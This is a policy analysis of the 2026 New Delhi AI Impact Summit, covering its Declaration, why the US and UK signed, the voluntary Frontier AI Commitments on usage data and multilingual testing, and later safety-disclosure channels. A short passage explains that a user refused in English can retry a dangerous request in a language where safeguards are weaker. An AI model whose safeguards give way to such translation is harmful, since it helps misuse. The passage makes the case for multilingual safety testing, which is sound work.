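**The Trusted AI Commons** is the product closest to safety. It was still called the "AI Safety Commons" at a working group event before the summit, according to the programme in CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*. Under its framework, it would be a shared library of tests, benchmarks, auditing tools and methods for reducing bias. India would host a small secretariat, and an informal steering group would meet twice a year. In February 2026 its supporters were the UN children's agency, UNICEF, and 22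 countries, including Britain, France, Japan and Nigeria but not the United States.

CPPR gives the example of officials in Nigeria or Tanzania, who could use the library's shared benchmarks to check whether an AI system they planned to buy treated people fairly. This would help governments with few technical staff. But the library would hold testing tools, and developers would not have to add their own results, so it would not amount to safety disclosure.

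The remaining products are mostly guides. The working group on skills produced principles that 24 countries endorsed, and the International Labour Organization helped write a playbook on workers' transition to an AI economy. The unnamed platform in the Declaration is apparently the Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, which 20 countries and UNICEF backed, although the signatories did not use the word "inclusion" when they took note of it.

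### How do the four summit texts compare?

Singh and colleagues counted references to "AI safety" in the four main texts. The table shows their counts alongside corrected signatory totals and what each text includes about frontier developers. For Seoul, it covers only the leaders' declaration.

| Text | Signatories | References to "AI safety" | On companies that build frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
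| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | "A particularly strong responsibility" for safety |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | Leaders "note" the companies' safety promises |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | Signatories "note" earlier voluntary commitments |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 | Signatories recognise "industry-led voluntary measures" |

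These counts are rough. Singh and colleagues do not say whether they included related words such as "safe", and some mentions are incidental. For example, one use of "safety" in the Paris statement, as reproduced by the Prime Minister of Canada, is part of the Bletchley summit's name. Even so, a fall from 15 to zero is too large for the counting method to explain.

A separate count of the New Delhi text covers exact words in the body and headings, but not the list of signatories. "Safety", "risk", "frontier" and "transparency" do not occur. "Access" occurs seven times, once in a heading.

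More surprisingly, "inclusive" and "inclusion" do not occur either. Modi had used "inclusive" on the day of the summit, and the government had put up posters around Delhi saying that for India, AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE". Access means that people can get hold of a technology, while inclusion also covers whether it works for them and whether they had a part in shaping it. For example, a chatbot that handles the local dialect badly could be available in every Indian village without being inclusive.

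The number of signatories rose as the references to safety fell, except at Seoul, because the hosts invited few leaders. Cutting the safety language may partly explain India's long list of signatories, but the Bletchley declaration addressed severe risks and also attracted broad support.

### How much of the investment was new?

Much of the publicity in New Delhi was about money, as it had been in Paris. Nolan reported that Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology in India over the next two years. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, gave a higher total, with $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for other advanced technology.

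Two Indian conglomerates account for most of this. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres that run on renewable power. Together the pledges exceed the minister's $200 billion, but they cover a much longer period. If both companies spent evenly, they would invest a little over $50 billion in the first two years. Published accounts of the pledges do not separate new spending from projects the companies were already planning.

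Some of the foreign investment had been announced before the summit. Official summaries after the summit included Google's $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, which the Press Information Bureau had already listed on 8 February, eight days before the summit opened, along with large commitments from Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft also said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030, building on the $17.5 billion it had promised India the year before.

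The pledges that look new were mostly smaller. Blackstone led a $600 million investment in Neysa, an Indian company that rents out computing power for AI. Google announced two funds of $30 million each, one for AI in government and one for AI in science. The venture capital firms General Catalyst and Lightspeed committed $5 billion and $10 billion respectively.

Private data centres in India do not necessarily widen access, since their owners decide who can use them and at what price. The government's own computing scheme is more relevant because it offers Indian researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, for under 100 rupees (a little over a dollar) an hour. The government says this is less than half the usual price worldwide. At the summit, it promised another 20,000 processors within weeks. This was one of the few measures on access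 that included a figure, and it covered only India, not the other 89 countries that signed.

The building plans are also hard to reconcile with the "planet" sutra. Singh and colleagues cite estimates that Indian data centres used 150 billion litres of water in 2025 and will use 358 billion by 2030. Most are in cities already short of water, such as Chennai and Delhi, and developers can build them without a full environmental impact assessment. The Declaration's signatories "underscore the importance" of energy-efficient AI but do not mention water.

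### Critics and defenders of the new agenda

Amnesty International said the summit had failed to secure commitments to end "destructive practices" by governments and technology companies. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* lists Amnesty's examples as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions. Amnesty also argued that voluntary pledges cannot replace laws that prevent abuses and give victims a remedy.

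The welfare example shows the weak point in India's argument, which is that AI can exclude poor people as well as help them. In 2024 Amnesty had warned that automated systems in India and elsewhere could wrongly deny people benefits because of bad data, bias or too little human oversight. A government that rolls out AI quickly may both help and exclude poor people. The Declaration covers people who lack access to AI but has no provision for those who want to challenge the result when AI is used on them.

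Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, told Perrigo that "correct words" had served "an insidious narrative of inevitability". She was still waiting for discussion of "job eliminations", electricity and the effect on artists. The omission was serious for India, whose huge technology workforce may be especially vulnerable to AI that writes software. Choudhary slightly overstated it, since the summit had panels on labour markets and the playbook on workers. But on jobs, the Declaration covers only skills and training, and does not mention the possibility that AI will destroy jobs faster than people can retrain.

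In March, Indian officials said they expected AI to cause "short-term disruptions" followed by new opportunities, as earlier technologies had (National e-Governance Division, *'Ask Our Experts' Showcases Key Outcomes of India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). They may be right, but they offered no evidence that AI will follow the earlier pattern, and even a short-term disruption can be hard on people who lose their wages.

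The best defence of the summit is that it raised subjects governments should be willing to discuss. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of the AI auditing start-up Humane Intelligence, praised the slogan "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". She told Perrigo that no credible AI summit in the West would have had such a tagline, and she liked the message that "it's credible to talk about happiness, welfare, and flourishing". The South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries, similarly argued that much of global AI governance marginalises those countries' priorities, and that the New Delhi summit put them at the centre.

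Chowdhury was defending the aim, while Amnesty and Choudhary were mainly criticising the lack of means to achieve it, so the two positions do not really conflict. Bletchley's organisers had paid little attention to whether a farmer in Bihar or a nurse in Lagos would ever benefit from AI, and India was right to correct that. But India's own text gave them very little to rely on. It offered no funding or right of appeal, only a list of products that their governments had agreed to take note of.

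## Why did the United States and Britain sign in New Delhi?

On 20 February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." A day later the Indian government released the Declaration, which listed the United States among its endorsers. Neither the United States nor Britain appears to have publicly explained why it signed. The text explains the American signature fairly well, because it omitted almost everything the Americans reportedly disliked in Paris. Britain's signature is harder to explain, because the new text was no stronger on the two points that Britain had called too weak.

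### What Kratsios rejected

The order of events misleadingly makes the US signature look like a sudden reversal of Kratsios's speech. EU governments had received a nearly final text ten days before he spoke, so he could have known what his government was about to endorse. The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* reports that India had planned to publish the text on the day of his speech but waited another day to "maximise" the number of signatories. More than 70 had already signed.

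In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) spoke mostly about other institutions. He called the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" a "clearly positive development", though he suspected that the new names were mostly "cosmetic". As an example of what was still wrong, he cited the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which he accused of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He described climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that serve as excuses for central control. He also told governments that putting their people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

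The second of those complaints does not apply to the Declaration, because its signatories promise to work together "while respecting national sovereignty" and its products are voluntary. The Declaration is much more open to the first complaint.

Kratsios supported some regulation, in the form of national rules written sector by sector. He said that lack of public trust was holding back the use of AI in America, and that policies to "safeguard the public interest" were necessary to earn that trust. The Declaration's passage on security similarly connects trust with policy frameworks that promote "the public interest", and it recognises voluntary measures led by industry. MeriTalk, an American trade publication, noted how well this matched the Trump administration's positions. The match doesn't show that American officials wrote the passage, because many other governments use the same phrases.

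### What had changed since Paris?

The table compares the two closing texts on the main subjects the Americans reportedly objected to in Paris. It also includes gender equality, which is close to the reported complaint about diversity.

| Subject | Paris statement | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | In the title and among the priorities | Absent |
| Gender equality | A subject for "global reflection" | Absent |
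| Environment | AI that is "sustainable for people and the planet", and an observatory on energy use | Energy-efficient AI, and a mention of "natural resources" |
| United Nations | Support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | Absent |
| Global governance | A priority to coordinate it | Absent; "international cooperation" instead |

Only the environment remained in a recognisable form, and the signatories treat it largely as a question of efficiency and cost. Kratsios could easily accept that. He himself mentioned AI's "enormous energy and material demands" as a reason poorer countries struggle to pay for it.

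The Ministry of External Affairs text also lacks the words "sustainable", "climate" and "human rights". Its language on international cooperation is general enough for governments to describe it in opposite ways. On the day Kratsios rejected global governance, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as part of its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance".

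In New Delhi the United States signed alongside China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. China's signature, a possible reason for the American refusal to sign in Paris, was therefore probably not the main one.

### Who took the words out?

The EU's papers give a rough timetable. On 15 January 2026, five weeks before the summit's main day, the Council of the EU circulated *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), a notice that the European Commission planned to begin talks on a declaration. EU governments had authorised such talks ten weeks before the Paris summit. The earliest public draft appears to be the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February and marked "revised".

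The February draft differs from the final Declaration only in corrections to spelling, grammar and punctuation, such as replacing "complimentarily" with "complementarity". It already includes the phrase about national sovereignty and omits inclusion, gender equality, the UN and governance. The version that the Council of the EU circulated for endorsement on 13 February has the same wording. Any bargaining over substance ended before delegates arrived in New Delhi.

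The main claim about what happened before then comes from the consultancy DGA Group, whose *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that some provisions "appear to have been softened under external pressure". As examples, it says that negotiators renamed the proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", and that the final text omits "inclusivity" despite Modi's emphasis on it. It does not identify who applied the pressure.

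Singh and colleagues confirm that the working group had proposed an AI Safety Commons, but the draft of 10 February uses the later name. The name probably changed in the two months before that draft, since the group was still talking about "operationalizing AI safety" on 11 December 2025, at an official event described in IIT Madras' *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025). The change affected the label more than the contents, since CPPR points out that the framework for the library still describes a store of "technical AI safety resources".

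The evidence on "inclusivity" is weaker, because Modi's use of the word in a speech on 19 February does not show that it was in an earlier draft. But the Declaration's headings also replace the working groups' "inclusion" with "access" and "safe" with "secure". Both changes are in the direction Washington preferred, so they are unlikely to be accidental.

They could still have been India's idea. According to the Carnegie Endowment, India chaired all seven working groups, alongside co-chairs from other countries. Singh and colleagues write that India did not push for "safety" to appear in the Declaration. In the podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who chaired the group on safe and trusted AI, said that opening a summit in the global South with existential risk would have been the wrong way to frame the subject,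 when AI could improve basic services for so many people.

Ravindran's co-chairs came from Brazil and Japan, and he recalled disagreeing with them only about mechanisms and wording, not about the substance of the group's work. All three thought that regulation should not hold back adoption. The group also wrote a guidance note on AI governance, and Ravindran said that "almost none" of the 22 countries behind it would have supported a prescriptive version. He was defending documents he had helped to produce, and he was not describing the talks on the Declaration itself. Even so, his account makes it hard to believe that India and its partners wanted a demanding text and only the United States stood in the way.

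The EU also had reservations and, according to DGA Group, withheld support for some of the products because it thought they duplicated existing UN mechanisms. This may also explain why the signatories often only "took note" of items. The United States wanted to keep UN processes out of the text, while the EU objected to creating rivals to them, so both had a reason to prefer weak wording.

The most likely explanation is that India wanted a long list of signatories that included the United States, was not strongly attached to the language of safety, and gave up "inclusion" in return. An earlier draft could confirm or refute this.

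### American technology as "sovereign AI"

Kratsios also used the New Delhi summit to promote American AI technology. He told delegates that more than three quarters of the billion people on America's leading AI platforms were outside the United States. Many of their governments worried about this dependence, and he offered them a new definition of sovereignty, under which a country is sovereign if it owns "best-in-class technology" and its people gain from it. He said of American firms, "They build it; it's yours". On this view, a country can buy American chips, cloud services and models instead of building everything itself, keep sensitive data within its borders, and let its own companies build on the American technology.

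The offers that came with the speech are listed in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026):

- The Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the packages of technology that America exports.
- The Treasury would start a fund at the World Bank to help countries adopt AI, and the Export-Import Bank and other agencies would add new financing.
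- A "Tech Prosperity Corps" within the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help run AI in public services.
- The government's standards institute would help to develop common standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

Some of this would meet real needs. Kratsios named money and technical skill as the two extra barriers for developing countries, and the Declaration provides neither. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) saw his references to partnership and local needs as a sign that Washington was willing to adapt its pitch. But owning a data centre does not give a country control over the models that run in it or over the next shipment of chips. According to DGA Group, President Macron told the summit that France and India were determined not to depend on a "totally U.S." or "totally Chinese" model.

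The New Delhi declaration calls for "wide-scale adoption" of AI, which helps promote the products of the country that sells the most of it. Refusing to sign the host's declaration would also have been a bad way to begin a trip meant to sell American AI. The Americans faced unusually little competition from China, which was barely present, partly because the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year. But Vance had also wanted foreign governments to choose American technology, and he left Paris without signing. The wish to export can explain why Washington preferred to sign in New Delhi, but Washington also needed a text it could accept.

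### What the United States got from India directly

On 6 February, two weeks before the summit, the two governments announced a framework for an interim trade agreement (the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026)). The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the deal would lower tariffs on all American industrial goods (USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on Joint Statement for a Trade Deal* (2026)). A week later, Keshap (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the summit a "unique opportunity" to bring the two countries closer on technology, guided by democratic and market principles.

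On 20 February, the day of Kratsios's speech, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries working to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. Britain was already a member. At the same event, Indian and American officials signed a joint statement on an "India-U.S. AI Opportunity Partnership" as an addendum to the group's declaration, according to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative*.

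The United States and India were much more direct in their bilateral text than in the summit's own. They rejected the "paralysis of fear" and agreed to align their regulatory systems, according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who signed the bilateral text, said both sides would champion a "pro-growth regulatory environment" for companies that build AI (Lokmat Times). The two governments also promised an approach that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

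Chandrasekhar and Ávila argue that agreements of this kind matter more than the Declaration. Recent trade deals, including the American one with India, require governments to change their laws on data flows and intellectual property in ways that favour the largest AI companies, while the Declaration contains no concrete commitments on shared technology. If they are right, Washington had little reason to fight over the summit text, because it was getting what it wanted through trade deals. No public document makes the American signature a condition of any of these deals, or the reverse, though the timing suggests that both governments wanted to avoid disputes that week.

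### Did the text meet Britain's two objections?

Britain sent its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Wired-Gov's *India AI Impact Summit* describes Lammy's interviews and a reception at the High Commissioner's residence, but does not explain why Britain signed. The best available test is to check the 2026 text against what the government said in 2025.

Britain's first objection to the Paris statement was that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance". The New Delhi text is less clear on this, since it leaves out even the two UN bodies.

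Britain's second objection was that the Paris statement did not deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security". The New Delhi statement does slightly better, because "secure" appears in a heading and the signatories recognise "the importance of security in AI systems". Singh and colleagues credit India with widening the discussion from safety to security. But the statement adds little on national security. A system that is secure against hackers can still help its user plan an attack, and the signatories mention neither biological weapons nor cyberattacks.

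Downing Street had also complained in 2025 that the Paris text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity". The New Delhi text resolved that complaint, since most of it is about adoption, skills and growth. It also met the looser test that the prime minister's spokesman applied on the day Britain refused to sign in Paris, that Britain would sign only "initiatives that are in the UK's national interests" (The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign 'inclusive' AI declaration at summit*).

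Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi strengthens the suspicion that the American position strongly influenced its refusal in Paris. If Britain had refused mainly because of vague wording, it should have hesitated over a vaguer text a year later. But it signed once Washington did, which fits a refusal made mainly to avoid standing apart from the United States. Two cases are limited evidence, though, and Britain had other reasons to sign. Every other G7 country endorsed the Declaration, so refusing would have left Britain alone among its closest allies. Britain was also using the summit to promote its companies to Indian buyers.

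Britain backed the Trusted AI Commons, which the United States did not, so it was not simply copying the United States. The Commons fits Britain's interest in testing AI better than anything in the Declaration does.

### An industry agenda or an opening for cooperation?

Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, said that the wide endorsement of the New Delhi declaration, "especially from the US", showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public, according to an AFP report carried by Free Malaysia Today. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), an essay published before the summit, describes each meeting in the series as a "complex tussle" between the host country's ambitions and the AI industry.

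Wide endorsement alone proves little, since the Bletchley Declaration was also widely endorsed. Many of the governments that signed in New Delhi have no AI industry to please and wanted access. The American signature is stronger evidence for Kak's argument. The United States had refused an earlier text with social and environmental aims, then accepted one without them, though neither text placed duties on companies. Ravindran's account partly supports her. No companies sat in his working group, but he said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia were all happy to back the Commons. Their approval is not enough to condemn it, because a shared library of tests is still useful if the industry likes it.

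A more hopeful commentary from Brookings suggests that the signature "might reveal some openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation", even from an administration that rejects binding international rules and has left several multilateral organisations. The American successor to the AI Safety Institute still convenes a voluntary, non-binding international network of such bodies. However, the United States did not join the Trusted AI Commons, even though the initiative was voluntary, technical and popular with American companies. It endorsed only a general text, which is weak evidence of openness.

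Stuart Russell, who had condemned the Paris draft, told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build on them to reach legally binding ones. The day before, Kratsios had ruled out binding commitments at the international level. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubted that other governments could make Washington reconsider. He told Perrigo that frontier AI is so concentrated in the United States and, to a lesser extent, China that nothing forces the two countries to coordinate with anyone else.

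## What did AI companies agree to disclose in New Delhi?

AI companies agreed in New Delhi to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their products, and to work on better tests in languages other than English. They did not promise to disclose what their models could do if misused. These voluntary pledges, called the New Delhi commitments, are separate from the Declaration that governments signed. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the pledges on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

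### Who joined?

The Asia Group, a consultancy, names eleven participants in its review of the summit, *The big picture India’s AI trajectory from consensus to capability* (2026). Seven are foreign (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket). Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists the same participants except Amazon and Cohere. Neither list is presented as complete, so other companies may have joined.

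All seven foreign companies had also signed the Seoul commitments and published a safety framework by the Paris deadline. The companies with the worst record on frameworks are missing from both New Delhi lists. Mistral is one of them, although its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote at the summit. According to Nolan, Mensch argued that every government and hospital that depends on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button".

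No Chinese developer is on either list. Chinese companies dominate the market for open models, which are cheap to adapt, and DGA Group expects much of the Global South to welcome them. So some of the models that poorer countries can most easily afford come from companies that made no commitments in New Delhi.

The word "frontier" in the commitments' official title applies only loosely to the Indian participants. Sarvam launched two language models at the summit that work in 22 Indian languages, but DGA Group describes frontier models as a future goal for Sarvam.

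### What are the terms?

| | Usage | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Official title | "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage" | "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations" |
| Main promise | Publish anonymised, aggregated statistics | Work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise |
| Publication | Yes | No stated promise to publish test results |
| Deadline | The next summit, in June 2027 | None stated |
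| Left to each company | What to count, and whether to publish alone or through an international project | Which tools and test methods to use |

The Asia Group's account gives the deadline. *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework* (Kumar, 2026) describes the choice between publishing directly and working through international collaborations.

Commentators disagree about how much companies promised on languages. The ministry's wording, reported in IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026), is mostly about building the means of testing, "while preserving flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies". *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a clear but non-binding requirement that companies test their own models. DGA Group goes further and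 says companies promised to extend safety testing to more languages.

The ministry's wording best supports the modest reading, under which a company could help write a Tamil benchmark, never publish its own model's score, and still reasonably say it had kept its commitment.

### How does usage disclosure work?

A chatbot company has records of what millions of people have typed. To publish figures without exposing anyone, it can have software summarize the task in each conversation, such as "write a cover letter" or "find an error in a spreadsheet", leaving out names and other personal details. The software then groups similar summaries and drops groups with very few people in them, because an unusual task in a small town might identify someone. The company can match the remaining groups to a standard list of occupations and publish a table of percentages, perhaps broken down by country and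 month.

The companies did not agree in New Delhi on a common method for these disclosures, so two of them could sort the same conversations differently and publish figures that aren't comparable.

Such figures are good at showing where people have taken up AI. Microsoft estimates that people in the Global North use AI at roughly twice the rate of people in the Global South (Smith and Crampton, 2026, *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*). That estimate could inform a ministry that had assumed its citizens were keeping up. Microsoft also plans to give data to a Global AI Adoption Index that the World Bank is preparing. The data will show which AI models appear in public projects on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing website, and will include aggregated signals from a Microsoft service that companies use to run AI models.

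Jobs are much harder to study this way. Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 4 per cent of a chatbot's Indian conversations in March and 6 per cent in September. Bookkeepers may be working faster, or their employers may be replacing them. Shopkeepers who never had a bookkeeper may have started doing their own accounts. The percentage could also rise because people used the chatbot less for other tasks, such as writing poems. To distinguish these explanations, a government would need wage records or employment surveys from the same months, which AI companies don't have.

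GitHub's figures illustrate the difficulty. It has 24 million developers in India, and Smith and Crampton report that the number was growing by more than 36 per cent a year at the end of 2025. That suggests great interest in programming, but the figures don't show how many of these developers have paid jobs, or whether AI has made such jobs easier or harder to find.

Companies also see only part of what people do with AI. At the summit, Cohere's research arm launched open models that support more than 70 languages and can run on people's own devices. A developer normally has no record of conversations on those devices, so its usage figures will not include them.

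Usage figures are a poor way to detect dangerous misuse, partly because protecting privacy can mean leaving out very small groups of users, such as people asking how to poison a water supply. A company could count attempted misuse separately, but the announced terms don't commit it to do so.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, was more enthusiastic. Its *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* connected the use of real-world data with the coalition's goal of moving beyond "black box" systems. It credited this to the Delhi Declaration, although the promise on usage data is in the company commitments. However, usage figures reveal little about the systems themselves. For example, they can show that nurses ask a model about drug doses, but not how often the model gets the dose wrong.

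### Why do models get worse in some languages?

Language models learn from far more text in English than in languages such as Chichewa, which is spoken in southern Africa. They therefore learn less of Chichewa and of what its speakers know, and make more mistakes when using it.

Safeguards can weaken for a similar reason. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples. If most of those examples are in English, the model may be able to answer a dangerous request in another language but fail to refuse it.

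Tests often miss these failures because they have the same gaps in language coverage. People speak about 7,000 languages, and English has far more tests than any other. A Microsoft Research survey of multilingual tests, cited by Bhatia and colleagues, found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test.

Translating English tests is quick but doesn't solve the problem. Tuberculosis is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a Western medical test and its Hindi translation may both include little about it. A model could then score well without being able to answer questions that Indian patients often ask. Smith and Crampton add that machine translation fails in predictable ways when a local expression changes the meaning of a sentence.

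Microsoft is helping to expand AILuminate, a benchmark for AI safety and security, with material written for each language from the start. The pilot has 7,000 prompts that combine text and images, in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean. Institutions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore are taking part.

Another Microsoft project, Samiksha, tests models on situations that Indian users face. Community health workers told the developers which words people use for their symptoms, what stops them from getting care, and how long they want answers to be, none of which a translated test would contain.

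### Is multilingual testing safety work?

There is a good case that it is. A patient who gets bad advice about an overdose in Tamil has suffered a safety failure by any ordinary definition. The stronger argument concerns deliberate misuse. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request in English, a user in London or Chicago can translate the request and try again in a language with weaker safeguards. A developer that fixes a weakness in Tamil therefore also protects people who don't speak it.

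But this depends on what companies test. The ministry's summary is about "effectiveness" across languages and cultures, which a company could measure with questions about crop prices. Such a test is useful to farmers, but it wouldn't show whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. The New Delhi promise allows for serious safety testing in many languages but doesn't require any. The number of languages tested also matters, because an attacker needs only one in which a model's safeguards are weak, and AILuminate's pilot adds five.

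### What would a health ministry still not know?

Suppose an American developer that signed both the Seoul and the New Delhi commitments releases a new model. Kenya's health ministry must decide whether clinics may use the model to answer patients' questions in Swahili, and whether hospitals need to prepare for criminals who use it to break into their computers. The table lists eight things the ministry would want to know, and whether the developer has promised to make each one public.

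| What the ministry needs to know | Seoul | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| What dangerous things can the model do? | Partly: public reporting on risk assessment, with exceptions | No |
| What level of risk would the company refuse to accept? | Yes | No |
| Which safeguards does the model have? | Partly: the general plan, but not necessarily the details for this model | No |
| Who outside the company has tested it? | Partly: an explanation of outsiders' role, "if at all" | No |
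| Has it been involved in any serious incidents? | No | No |
| How do people use it? | No | Yes, in aggregated form |
| How well does it work in Swahili? | No | Partly: work on tests, but no stated promise to publish scores |
| Whom can the ministry contact in an emergency? | No | No |

The New Delhi commitments are more useful for the decision about clinics. If the developer tests the model in Swahili and chooses to publish the results, the ministry will have better evidence than it could have expected from the Seoul commitments alone. Usage figures might also show that Kenyans are already asking the model about their health.

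They don't help with the decision about hospitals. For that, the ministry would turn to the developer's safety framework and anything the company had published about this model. The framework should define how much hacking ability the company considers too much, but it may not show how close the new model came to that level.

Neither set of commitments includes a promise to report incidents to the public or to foreign governments. In Seoul the companies affirmed some existing good practices, which, in AGORA's copy of the text, include working "toward information sharing" and encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws. Under the second practice, a Kenyan researcher could report a flaw to the developer, but the developer would not have to warn Kenyan hospitals about it.

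The lack of an emergency contact is the hardest gap to excuse, because a telephone number for health and security ministries would reveal no secrets and cost very little. For withholding details of dangerous capabilities, companies can at least argue that disclosure would help criminals or competitors.

The answers also depend on who built the model. For a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which did not sign in Seoul and is not on the New Delhi lists, every entry in the table would be "No".

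### What has happened since February 2026?

Companies have 16 months, until the Geneva summit in June 2027, to publish their usage figures, so none could have missed the deadline by December 2026. The original Seoul signatories had less than nine months to write a safety framework, which was arguably harder for a company that had never written one.

Some of the work began before the commitments. Smith and Crampton described Microsoft's plans for usage data and for AILuminate on 17 February, two days before Vaishnaw's announcement. The summit week's commercial news also included Anthropic's agreement to develop locally relevant tests with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, which work in India. If these companies publish good results in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the commitments contributed. The commitments may matter more for companies that had no such plans.

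The Asia Group reports that companies are expected to describe their progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process. The framework is voluntary and grew out of the G7's work on AI in 2023. Companies can submit reports at any time, and those that arrived by 1 September 2026 will inform the next review, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

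The choice of channel is a little odd, since the scheme is for reports on how companies govern AI and manage its risks, which are the subjects the companies left out of their New Delhi promises. Brookings describes the OECD's job as receiving the reports, publishing them and analysing the combined data. This work is useful but doesn't include an audit, so if a company reports that it has improved its testing in Bengali, readers will mostly have to take its word.

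Bhatia and colleagues worry that the language promise could become a "box-checking exercise". They want companies to publish detailed test results at regular intervals and to explain what they changed in response. They also want independent researchers to be able to test models without legal threats from the developers. Some companies already give researchers special access, but this lets a company choose who tests its models.

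Outside testers could come from the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which 15 research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere launched at the summit. The network plans to do safety research suited to developing countries. If it had access to the models, it could check the companies' claims about languages spoken in those countries.

### A good sign, or the wrong subjects?

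Stuart Russell, who had called the Paris draft negligent, was more positive about New Delhi. "That there were any commitments at all is a good sign," he told Nolan. He hoped they would start a process that ends in binding international agreements, through which governments "ensure the safety of their peoples".

The EU and Californian laws that build on companies' safety frameworks are some precedent for his hope. But making the New Delhi commitments binding would require companies to publish usage statistics and work on language tests. They could still withhold information about a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

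Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, made this complaint more directly. He told Nolan that people had discussed risks "from child safety to national security risks to loss of control" in the corridors with more urgency than ever, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". His institute campaigns on such risks, so it would probably have been hard to satisfy. But DGA Group, a business consultancy that does not campaign on them, also reported that weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control came up often at side events and were largely absent from what political and business leaders discussed in public.

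India had partly dealt with the less extreme dangers elsewhere. On 10 February it announced rules giving platforms three hours to take down certain deepfakes, and after talks between Modi and Macron it seemed ready to restrict children's use of social media. These measures address some of Brakel's concern about child safety. They also show that the Indian government was willing to impose strict duties with deadlines on technology companies when it thought a harm was serious enough.

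The summit did not ask the companies how they were keeping the promises they made in Seoul. This weakens a defence one could argue for the summit, that the Seoul commitments still stood and India was free to add new subjects without repeating the old ones. In the speech announcing the new promises, Vaishnaw did say that countries must "find collective solutions for mitigating risks".

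## Where did demands for safety disclosure go after Paris and New Delhi?

The demand for safety disclosure moved out of the summits and partly into law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine frontier developers that don't account for severe risks, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Voluntary disclosure continued through an OECD questionnaire, government testing, and outside assessors whom Anthropic and OpenAI let into their companies. But the first government or assessor to receive the most sensitive information usually doesn't pass it on.

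| Channel | What developers disclose | Who receives it | Penalty | What other governments see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD reporting framework | Answers about how they manage risks | The public | None | Everything |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessments, safeguards and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or removal from the EU market | Nothing by right outside the EU |
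| California's law | Safety frameworks, reports on new models, and serious incidents | The public; incident reports go to a state office | Up to $1 million per violation | Published documents only |
| American pre-release testing | Access to unreleased models | US agencies | None in the executive order | Nothing by right |
| Outside assessors | Access inside the company, on agreed terms | The assessors | None | Whatever the assessors publish |

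### The OECD questionnaire

The OECD launched its reporting framework on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. Companies use it to show how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, which asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions, such as identifying risks and reporting on them publicly. The first version had 39 questions, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

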